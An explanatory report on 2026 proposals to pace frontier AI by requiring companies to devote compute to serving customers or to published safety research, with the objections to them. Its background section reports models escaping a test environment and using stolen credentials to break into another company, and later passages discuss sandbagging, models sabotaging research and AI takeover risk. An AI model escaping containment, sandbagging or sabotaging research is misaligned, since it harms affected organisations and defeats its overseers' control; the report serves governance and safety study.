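# Requiring AI companies to prioritise serving customers over training new models

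## What AI companies use computing power for, and what the rule would change

In 2026 several policy writers proposed that governments require the leading AI companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on serving customers. The companies would keep selling their existing models but have less computing power left for building stronger ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* that August. The paper gives 70% as an example of the share, and 100% as one way to stop the development of stronger models for a time.

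### The uses of compute

*Compute* is the field's word for computing power, which in practice means specialised chips that a company owns or rents by the tens of thousands in data centres. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Because the chips differ in speed, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, suggests converting the hours each kind runs into hours of one standard Nvidia chip, the H100.

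*Training* is the computation that creates or changes a model. A language model begins with pre-training, in which chips process a huge amount of text and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November 2026 to January. Later stages change the model further. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

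*Inference* is running a finished model. When someone asks Claude to find the bug in a piece of code, the chips process the question and produce an answer one token (a small unit of text) at a time. Running the model for customers is *external inference*. Dean and Larsen include in this the Claude.ai website, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, which other firms' software uses to call the model. Running it for Anthropic's own staff is *internal use*, as when an engineer has Claude write part of the next model's training code or a team runs a new model through safety tests before release. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a May 2026 podcast interview that the company could serve billions of dollars of revenue with the compute its own employees use (transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*).

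*Research compute* is all the computing power a company uses to improve its models. It includes the big training runs, which are the part outsiders hear about, and the work researchers do before them. They try out algorithms and data in many smaller experiments, use existing models to write or filter training data, and have coding agents (models that carry out programming jobs on their own) build and run the tests.

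AI research uses inference as well as training. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks, called rollouts, are inference, and Rao describes the whole method as "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function". A rule that simply required 70% inference would therefore do very little, because a company could meet it with rollouts and coding agents, all working on the next model. The proposals instead specify *external* inference, which depends on who receives the output. Even this distinction is not perfectly clean, because a company can train on its customers' conversations. The chips that serve those customers then also produce research data, and Dean and Larsen put such traffic in a separate category in their accounts.

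Some computing power is used for neither serving customers nor training new models. This includes safety research, which need not make models more capable, though much of it does, and classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. Other machines are idle because they are spares, broken or newly installed.

### Why serving and research compete for the same chips

The same chip can serve customers or run experiments, and Anthropic often uses its chips for both. Rao says on Invest Like the Best that the company uses its Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips "fungibly" for model development, internal use and customers, and can move them between these uses on fairly short notice. The show's description mentions daily meetings to divide them up. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s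 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Companies also cannot get more computing power quickly. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, when it can only guess at demand. As Rao puts it, nobody can order a gigawatt of compute for next week. In the spring of 2026, companies across the industry appeared to have guessed too low. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people at several leading companies said they feared they had not secured enough chips, power or data-centre space. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

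When a company's computing power is fixed, using more of it for research leaves less for customers. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* gives an example from Microsoft. Investors were disappointed by the growth of Azure, the company's cloud business. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said growth would have been over 40% if she had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had instead put its own products and researchers first, and Azure's customers got the remainder.

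Rao says Anthropic will not let its compute for model development fall below a certain level, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. The proposed rule would instead set a minimum for serving customers and leave the rest for research.

The amount of computing power customers gain under the rule may differ from the amount research loses. A large training run needs thousands of fast, closely connected chips that constantly exchange results. Older chips and chips spread across small sites are poorly suited to this work but can serve customers well. Using them to serve customers would take nothing from the training run, though it might take something from smaller experiments or rollouts, which are less demanding. Customer demand also varies through the day, and research jobs that can be interrupted can run when demand is low, with almost no disadvantage to anyone. If a company had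 to keep those chips free for customers during those hours, it would lose that research without serving any more customers.

Chips taken out of research do not automatically go to serving customers. If a company pays for rented chips from a fixed research budget, and the law stops it from using them for research, it can let the lease lapse and keep the money.

### A company with 100 units

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for serving customers. For simplicity, research here includes all internal use. The government then sets an external-inference minimum of 70%.

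| | Before | Under the 70% minimum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | 70 | up 75% |
| Research | 60 | 30 | down 50% |

The company has moved 30 units from research to customers. The same required percentage is a much heavier burden for a company that mostly does research than for one with a big customer business. If this company already used 65 units for customers, it would have to move only 5, and research would fall by about 14%. If it used 20, it would have to move 50, and research would fall by more than 60%.

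The table assumes that customers want the extra 30 units. This was plausible for Anthropic in 2026, since its prospectus says that demand exceeds its available compute, but that doesn't show that customers would take 75% more service at the same price. Suppose they will take only 40 units at current prices. The company could cut its prices until they took 70. It could also comply by shrinking. Since 40 units are 70% of about 57, it could give up 43 rented units, serve customers as before, and keep 17 units for research. Computing power for research would fall by 71%, more than in the table, and customers would gain nothing.

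Growth can offset the rule's effect. If the company doubles its compute to 200 units, a 70% minimum leaves 60 for research, which is what it had before the rule. A minimum share makes research compute lower than it would otherwise be, but still lets it grow. A cap of 30 units on research compute would apply however many chips the company bought.

Halving research compute also would not necessarily halve progress. The rule as stated lets the company choose which 30 units to give up, and a sensible research director would drop the least promising experiments first and protect the next big training run. Estimating how much progress would slow is a separate and much harder problem than this arithmetic.

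### Why the idea arose in 2026

The proposals respond to a worry that AI has begun to do AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, according to a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Once models do the research, a company can in effect enlarge its research team overnight by moving chips from customers to internal use. It is unclear whether this has sped up progress yet. IFP notes that Anthropic's own measurements showed a higher trend with its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment,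 reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later reported similar but smaller incidents. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the AI companies asked for a way to slow down.

They did so in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signers at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and IFP later counted over 1,300. Among them were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted a tally from the first day, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.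 These shares are small but include many senior people. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

In a few sentences, the letter's signers argue that capabilities may soon grow faster than anyone can understand or control, that society may need to buy time, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view among the companies' leaders that week. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing* means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable systems are developed. The signers ask for the means to do this, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network,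 who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The letter does not specify a speed, an event that should trigger a slowdown or who should decide on one, and it does not mention compute. IFP objects that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that its request could cover many different policies. The signers also differ on whether a slowdown is necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, only that there should be a plan for one. Signing the letter therefore does not imply support for an external-inference minimum.

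That minimum is one attempt to fill the gap. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposal in about a week, in reply to the letter, and calls it tentative. IFP interprets pacing in a similar but less forceful way. It says that if automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk, government should give companies incentives to move compute and talent into serving customers, new applications and safety work. By the autumn there was still little agreement. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote in mid-November that the trouble with pacing was that no one knew what it meant.

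No government is known to have adopted such a rule by early December 2026. The proposals are aimed at the United States, where Amodei was still asking for a federal law on 30 November. Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run was voluntary. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin judged on 1 December that even a Congress much readier to act on AI would struggle to pass a strong bill, because President Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI rules and can veto it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the same week, treats limits on companies' compute as a hypothetical scenario, one among "countless proposals".

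## The proposals and their terms

To slow AI development, a regulator could limit the share of a company's compute used for research, the age of the models that help its researchers, or the size of a single training run. Each limit restricts different work and frees chips for different uses. The August paper from the AI Futures Project contains several kinds of rules, including the external-inference minimum.

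### The AI Futures Project's four options

The group assumes that the US federal government would impose its rules, though it thinks an agreement between companies, or action by state governments, might be enough for some of them. It has four options and would work through them roughly in this order, from the simplest to the hardest to run:

1. A temporary halt to improving the strongest models, including models that companies use only internally.
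2. Minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research.
3. A limit on how new, or how capable, a model may be if it helps with AI research.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The compute shares and the limit on research models are alternatives, and the group would have a government pick one.

The halt is a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume. One way to enforce it is an external-inference minimum of 100%. Every chip must then serve outside customers or stand idle, leaving a company none for training or experiments. Read literally, this also stops in-house safety research. The group would like to allow some, but expects trouble telling it apart from work that makes models stronger. It also acknowledges that a company could generate training data early and save it for later, and that its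 engineers could go on finding more efficient ways to run the models it already has. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away, the group might skip the halt.

### The 70% and 25% minimums

Under the compute-share proposal, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves about 5% for making models stronger, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. The percentages are examples. Either minimum alone would slow development if the government set it high enough, but the group prefers to combine them.

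The customer minimum and the safety commitment together are much tighter than the 70% minimum alone. The company with 100 units in the previous section kept 30 for research when only the customer minimum applied. Once it commits 25 of those to published safety work, it has 5 left for capability research and all other internal use, down from 60.

A company may be unable to meet both minimums if the government counts every chip. In the example accounts that Dean and Larsen drew up in November, 7% of a company's compute is idle. That leaves 93%, but the minimums for customers and safety research add up to 95%. The percentages presumably have to apply only to the compute in use.

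**Why publish the safety research?** Under a rule that reserves compute for safety research, someone normally has to decide which research counts. A program that finds errors in a model's reasoning, for example, might expose a model that is deceiving its users, but it could also score answers in reinforcement learning and so make the next model stronger. The company knows which use it intends, but an inspector often does not. The group expects most research to serve both purposes.

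Its answer is to have inspectors mainly check that the company has published the code and results. The company could still use this compute to invent a better training method, but it would have little reason to, because it would bear the whole cost and then hand the method to its competitors by publishing it. Outsiders would also notice a blatant case. A company could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to safety nonprofits.

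However, requiring publication can make the research worse. Safety experiments are more useful when they involve the code and methods behind a company's real products, but a company will keep those out of an experiment if it must publish every detail. The group would therefore let a company, with prior approval, withhold code that reveals its models' architecture (their internal design). The company's researchers could also ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that the company published any progress in capabilities.

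Nobody knows yet whether this balance can work, so the group would start the published share at around 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. The government would then adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety results without much capability progress, and only then raise the share to about 25%. With the customer minimum at 70% throughout, the first stage leaves 25% of compute for capability research and the second leaves 5%. Most of the second-stage cut therefore depends on the publication scheme working.

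The group considers one alternative nearly as good. Auditors would judge directly whether the work was safety research, and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would adjust the minimum according to that gain. The company could keep its secrets, but auditors would have to make the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

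The group would also have companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside, because such purchases could be used to get around the 70% reserved for customers. For example, an AI company could sell a data firm access to its model. The firm would have the model attempt a million programming problems, discard the failures and sell the successful attempts back. All of this would count as customer service in the accounts, although the AI company would have paid the firm to produce its rollouts for training.

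Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or on any other records they keep from serving customers. Otherwise a company could meet the minimum while its research still benefited from most of its compute.

Independent or government auditors would work inside the companies with access similar to a trusted employee's. They would check that the claimed customer traffic was real and that nothing from it fed into training. The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough.

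The government would also measure the companies' strongest models, including unreleased ones, and change the percentages if capabilities grew too fast or too slowly. The group suggests using a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, ideally with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. Adjusting the percentages this way would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. The group thinks auditors could usually catch it, for instance by training a model further on AI research tasks to see what it can do.

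### The nine-month rule

The alternative to compute shares would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. A model that finished training in January could go on sale in February, but the company's researchers could not use it to write training code until October.

Customers would then get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to speed up their work. The group likes this because society would have time to react to a model before that model helped build the next one. The delay would also postpone any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

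The rule does not reduce the compute a company spends on research. The company with 100 units could keep all 60 in research and work with older assistants. How much this slows its research depends on how much newer assistants would have helped. IFP cites evidence that the length of software task a model can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can complete tasks about 40% as long as the newest model can. If AI progress sped up, the gap would widen and the rule would slow the company's research more. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate itself therefore have less reason to object to the rule.

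Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but only if companies could not easily abuse the exemptions. One way to prevent abuse is to combine the rule with the published safety share and forbid AI safety research on the remaining compute. Companies could also get around the rule through other companies' products, so inspectors would have to make sure a company was not using a rival's newer model for its research (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

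One variant, a *freeze*, bars any model above a fixed level of capability from helping with AI research, whatever the model's age. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean also distinguish rules that delay only internal use from rules that delay release to customers as well. They slightly prefer a cap on research compute to any of these delays, but would ideally have both, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay has more effect in the long run.

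Dario Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published on 30 November, includes a delay much shorter than nine months. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to help develop more advanced ones.

### A limit on risk

The group's last option is to regulate danger directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit. A company could still advance quickly if it had a strong *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low.

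The group gives the example of limiting the risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% a month, where catastrophe means AI permanently taking control from humanity. It imagines assessors who expect that, without restrictions, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outdoing top human experts at almost everything. These assessors put the risk of a takeover at 75% if three companies go at full speed, and about 40% under the limit. The group notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

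The total risk under a 1% monthly limit depends heavily on how long the period lasts. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%, close to the group's figure. But the regime is supposed to slow progress, and if it added a year, the total would reach about 60%. Keeping the total near 40% would then require a monthly limit closer to 0.6%.

The group considers this the best regime if a government ran it well, because it rewards companies for reducing the danger itself, for example by choosing a safer method that needs ten times the compute. But it also requires the most preparation and relies on the assessors' judgement, so the group expects that an incompetent or malicious government would undermine it more than it would undermine the compute shares.

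### When to start, and the revised version of November

The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the milestone it calls *Automated Coder*, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. In August, some members thought starting aggressive pacing immediately would be clearly good on balance, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. They all wanted to try a moderate version immediately, especially a published safety share of 5 to 20%, so that the government and companies could learn how to run it.

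By 10 November Lifland was arguing on the group's behalf that the leading companies should begin pacing as soon as possible. A week later Dean and Larsen proposed capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027. In their example, which uses a slightly looser cap, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%, counting customer traffic that it trains on, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The rest of the freed compute goes to misuse classifiers and to research that adds little to capabilities, each rising from 4% to 11%.

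This version drops the August paper's minimum for customers. It caps only what a company may spend on capability research, so customers gain if the company decides it is worthwhile to sell them the freed compute.

This proposal also goes back to judging what research is for. Companies would log every job on their chips, then sort the jobs using both AI and human review. Work that improves capabilities at all would count towards the cap, even if it also helps safety, so much of the mixed research from the August paper would count as capability research. The proposal acknowledges that it has no precise definition of capability research and that many cases will be hard to classify.

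Each company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, and describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as doing little for capabilities. An outside auditor would verify what it published. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that companies already publish under California's SB 53. They would later move them into financial reports or a legally required disclosure, where false statements carry heavier penalties. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any of the details.

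### IFP's thresholds

Under a standing minimum, a company has to move compute from training to serving customers as soon as the rule takes effect. IFP's proposal would not require this until automated AI research became dangerous. Lifland calls the first kind of rule unconditional pacing and the second conditional pacing.

IFP's first step is to decide in advance what would be too dangerous. It gives this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. CAISI would consult AI companies, chipmakers and independent testers, then write guidelines on how much risk is unacceptable when AI carries out AI research, how closely people must supervise it, and what a company should do when it reaches a given level of capability or risk.

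The incentives to move compute and staff out of the dangerous research would begin only when a company crossed a threshold. IFP mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of the applications that compute and staff could go into. The safety work could include protecting society from what new models can do, for example through better cybersecurity.

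IFP's plan would give companies more freedom than the compute minimum, even after a threshold had been crossed. The government would then *consider* moving resources, and the guidelines would set the amount. They should also keep the companies commercially viable. The incentives apply to particular research activities, so a company could continue capability research that stayed below the thresholds. But IFP's plan is broader in some ways, because it covers researchers. A compute minimum would leave a company's best people free to keep working on the next model with fewer chips.

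IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and serving customers, but it advises against requiring this by law. A standing minimum share for customers could hardly work if disclosure were voluntary, because the government would need reliable figures from every company, including those that preferred to keep them private.

IFP does not think the automation of AI research justifies any reallocation yet, and it does not ask the government or companies to commit to one. It sees the guidelines mainly as practice for the aftermath of a sudden jump in capabilities. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for the Noahpinion blog, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. IFP also says progress under its form of pacing might still be much faster than it is today.

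### Calero's cap and tax on research

Felipe Calero, who posts on Substack as felipecalerof, published *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* in June 2026, before the employees' letter. Calero suggests a yearly cap on each company's total research compute, a tax on research compute below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs, but gives no figures for these measures. Calero is unsure that a slowdown will ever be desirable and wants the tools ready in case it is.

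The cap covers all the arithmetic operations a company performs for research, including those in failed runs. Calero would count any compute the company controls, and anything it spends on access to other companies' models, if the output benefits its research. The cap could rise over time at a rate the government adjusts.

The tax starts at a level of use high enough to spare small companies, and the rate rises towards the cap. Suppose the cap is 40 units and the tax begins at 20. A company that uses 60 units for research must give up 20. It will probably also drop some experiments on the 20 units that are taxed, if they aren't worth the tax.

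Calero combines a firm limit with a tax because some dangers may appear suddenly once models pass a certain point, which calls for a limit, while the strain on society grows more gradually, which suits a tax. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue. But companies will be willing to pay more as research becomes more profitable, so the tax will slow them less unless the government raises it.

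The limit on single training runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one run. Without the limit, that run could be about ten times as large as usual, because final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute by Calero's figures. That fraction rests mainly on an estimate for one company in one year.

Companies could earn a higher cap on research compute with an approved safety case for managing faster progress. The extra compute would compensate them for doing safety research, whereas the AI Futures Project would simply require them to do it.

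Calero imposes no duty to serve customers. A company could sell the freed compute, use it for purposes unrelated to research or stop renting it. Calero would discourage serving customers in one situation. If the most capable models caused mass unemployment, the government would tax their use, with higher rates for stronger models. An external-inference minimum would at the same time push companies to sell more inference.

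To decide when to start the restrictions, Calero suggests watching tests for dangerous capabilities, how much AI raises researchers' productivity, and the share of compute that companies use to run models for their own research. A central body would set the cap and tax. Because officials may react too slowly, the restrictions could tighten automatically when a measurement crossed a threshold, or follow a schedule that officials could override.

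The body would rely largely on the companies' own records. Calero would roughly check them by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the company's total. Even a rule with no customer minimum would therefore need a trustworthy figure for the compute that serves customers, because a company could hide research in that figure.

### Limits on the size of training runs

Limiting only training runs is an older idea. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have left companies free to work on better algorithms and buy better chips.

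The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has proposed lasting limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes three thresholds in MIRI's draft international agreement. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs above 10²² would need a declaration, official approval and oversight. The limit for post-training, the later stages that change an existing model, is 10²³. By rough arithmetic, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips take about a month to do 10²⁴ operations in training. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

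A run limit alone allows any number of experiments below the limit. Lifland worries that companies would keep improving their methods during the delay and then advance in a burst once a large run was legal. An external-inference minimum reduces the total compute for research, but a company could still use all its remaining compute for one very large run. Calero's run limit would prevent this, and regulators could add a similar limit to an external-inference minimum.

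A company could also try to get around a run limit by having a smaller model spend longer on each answer. Ruiloba Portilla finds that this helps up to a point, after which extra computation adds little, and that models with more training still get the best results. The external-inference minimum does not restrict this tactic, as long as the answers go to customers.

The table compares the main terms. Most of the numbers are examples, and their authors expect to change them.

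| Proposal | What it limits | By how much | When it starts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: halt | All compute except customer service | 100% for customers | As a stopgap, before the other options | Auditors |
| AI Futures Project: compute shares | Compute left for capability research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research (from about 5% at first) | By about Automated Coder, with trials at once | Auditors inside the companies, with help from whistleblowers |
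| AI Futures Project: nine-month rule | Models that help with AI research | At least nine months since training ended | By about Automated Coder, with trials at once | Auditors who review what models are doing |
| AI Futures Project: risk limit | Estimated risk of catastrophe | About 1% a month for each company | After more preparation | Independent risk assessors |
| Dean and Larsen | Share of compute for capability research | At most 15% | January 2027 | An outside auditor of published accounts |
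| IFP | Dangerous automated AI research | Left to future guidelines | When research crosses a risk threshold | CAISI writes the guidelines |
| Calero | Total research compute and single training runs | Caps and a rising tax, with no figures | On evidence of serious danger | A central body, using company records |
| MIRI | Single training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²², post-training ban above 10²³ | When countries adopt the agreement | Member countries, through chip tracking and checks on chip use |

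## The safety argument and the objections to it

Moving chips from research to customers makes AI safer only under certain conditions. The AI Futures Project does not set its argument out in steps, but the argument rests on four claims:

1. Companies make their models stronger mainly by spending computing power on research.
2. With less computing power for research, dangerous capabilities arrive later.
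3. People use the extra time to make AI safer.
4. Serving customers is the least harmful use of the chips taken out of research.

If the last claim is false, a government could still limit research, but it should put the chips to a different use. If one of the other claims is false, there is little reason for the rule.

### How far progress depends on research compute

According to Calero, most improvements in method come from experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Some methods also work only on large models. Calero's example is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning would have done little for a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), however many experiments researchers had run on it. A company with fewer chips can therefore test fewer ideas and may miss those that need a large model.

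Other progress needs few chips. Researchers publish their methods, and ideas spread between leading companies, so Calero thinks limits on each company might not be enough without a limit on the whole field. If, during a halt, engineers found cheaper ways to run models, coding agents and rollouts would also cost less once research resumed.

The effect of cutting research compute on the speed of AI progress is uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models several of the AI Futures Project's options. Gan assumes, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. Under that assumption, a company that lost half its research compute would still progress at about 71% of its former speed.

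### The critical window and the overhang

A month of delay helps more at some times than at others. Calero defines the *critical window* as the range of capabilities, just before models become dangerous, where preparation does the most good. In the window for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), researchers can experiment on models similar to the ones they worry about, and those models are good enough to help with the research. For unemployment, the window may open when AI starts to displace workers and there is political support for measures such as unemployment pay.

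A short early pause may not lengthen this window. Suppose the window would run from month 24 to month 30 without a pause, and companies stop training for the first six months. If progress then resumes at its old speed, the window runs from month 30 to month 36. Everyone has six more months before it opens, but it still lasts only six months.

Calero expects the real result to be worse, because of an overhang. During the pause, chipmakers keep improving their chips, companies keep building data centres and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, the same money buys a much more powerful model, and progress is faster for a while than it would have been without the pause, which Calero calls snapping back. If companies are still catching up when they reach the critical window, they pass through it in less than six months.

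Gan's model gives a rough estimate of this effect, using the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month advance from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts. If a company stops all research for the first 12 months while its stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, the model has it reaching the expert-beating level only about five months late. It would cover the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. Any better methods that people find during the pause would shorten the 2.1 months further, but the calculation leaves them out.

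Yet Gan finds that this pause would lower the risk even if safety researchers learned nothing from it. The company has a comparatively weak model during the pause, and afterwards it has less time with dangerous models before the period ends. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%. This result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster gains are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could raise the risk.

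Calero sees the months near dangerous capabilities as the best time to prepare, whereas in Gan's calculation that assumes no safety progress, they only add time for something to go wrong. Calero accepts that this can happen, since companies that spend those months without doing useful work give thieves longer to steal their models.

An external-inference minimum may leave a larger overhang than other ways of slowing down. The company keeps its chips, earns money with them and can buy more. Once the rule ends, it can quickly move many of its chips back to research. Calero expects a slowdown of several years to weaken demand for chips, which would slow hardware improvement and therefore the growth of the overhang. A rule that pushes companies to sell more inference would tend to keep that demand up.

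A commenter on the AI Impacts blog recalls that "overhang" has also been used to mean that running a trained model takes relatively little compute. This also matters here because a company with a huge stock of chips for serving customers could run an enormous number of copies of its next model as soon as the rule allowed.

The AI Futures Project worries about the overhang mainly under a long international agreement, because it thinks the US could slow down alone for about a year at most. Over longer periods the overhang also makes limits harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to build the forbidden models, and anyone who breaks the rule gains more. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements between countries to pause. In that model, a follower needs 12 months to catch up when the pause starts, but less than six after two years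 in which both sides comply.

Calero's remedy is to keep slowing progress throughout the window while letting capabilities rise gradually, which uses up some of the overhang. A 70% minimum suits this better than a 100% minimum because it leaves some compute for training. But a fixed percentage still adds little time near the end. Gan studies a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% and delays the final milestone by 12 months. By the same formulas, about 11 of those months come before the company is halfway up the capability range, and the upper half takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9.

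The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness. It says a constant share adds most of the extra time while AI capabilities are low, but time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. Adjustable percentages would help if the government raised the customer minimum as models improved.

Waiting for the critical window is also risky because nobody will know exactly when it opens. The AI Futures Project adds that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones. Calero prefers an adjustable slowdown but thinks a complete pause could be right in some cases, such as when harm arrives suddenly without good warning signs, or when preparation takes so long that a slowdown would not give people enough time.

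### Whether people use the time for safety

The customer minimum by itself reserves no compute for safety. Under a 70% minimum, a company could spend the other 30% on capability research, and competition would give it good reason to. The AI Futures Project therefore adds the published safety share.

Gan's results depend heavily on that share. In Gan's model, a company runs a risk every month it operates an AI model of a given strength, and a further risk each time it builds a stronger one. Slowing down does not change how much stronger the AI models eventually become, so the risk from building them stays the same, but the company spends more months operating each one along the way. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down therefore makes catastrophe more likely. With 25% of compute for safety and 7.7% for capability research, the chance rises by 5.4 percentage points. In ten versions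 of Gan's model with different assumptions about how safety research works, the same kind of rule lowers the chance by 15 to 71 points.

These results assume that safety research works, so they are not evidence that it does. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's guess that a well-run limit on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, then calculated how productive safety research must be for that to happen. A month of it, at a company's usual level of effort, would have to remove about 8% of all later danger. Nobody has measured the real figure. The 75% is also far higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

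The loss of in-house safety research under a 100% minimum would be serious. Researchers could not, for example, build a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as deceiving its users, so that they can study the flaw. Gan assumes that a company under such a halt would learn about safety at half its usual speed, perhaps by studying the models its customers use, but at more than twice its usual speed if it moved its research chips to safety work instead. These numbers are guesses, but a company will surely learn less without experiments. Outside researchers could still buy access to existing models and test them. The AI Futures Project also proposes the halt only as a stopgap, which limits the loss.

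Some safety work needs time more than computing power. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, listed what he would do with slower development, and Mowshowitz quotes the list in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Two items, better interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and automated alignment research, need computing power. But people could make progress on others even during a complete halt, including more experienced independent auditors, ways to govern superintelligent AI, and better protection against biological threats.

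The value of an early slowdown also depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to later ones. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which a company moves its research chips to safety work. If all the knowledge stays useful and safety research is equally productive throughout, pausing at once is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Gan then supposes that by the end of the period safety research is three times as productive and half of the earliest knowledge is useless. The best time to pause is then month 9, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. Pausing at once leaves a 30% chance, only slightly more, even though these assumptions favour Calero's view. However, the comparison leaves out snap-back, because Gan assumes that the company resumes at its old pace.

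### Whether customers should get the chips

A government that wants less research could let the freed chips sit idle, require companies to use them for safety research, or let companies decide. The AI Futures Project would have companies use most of the chips to serve customers so that they keep earning money, which should also make companies less likely to fight the rule.

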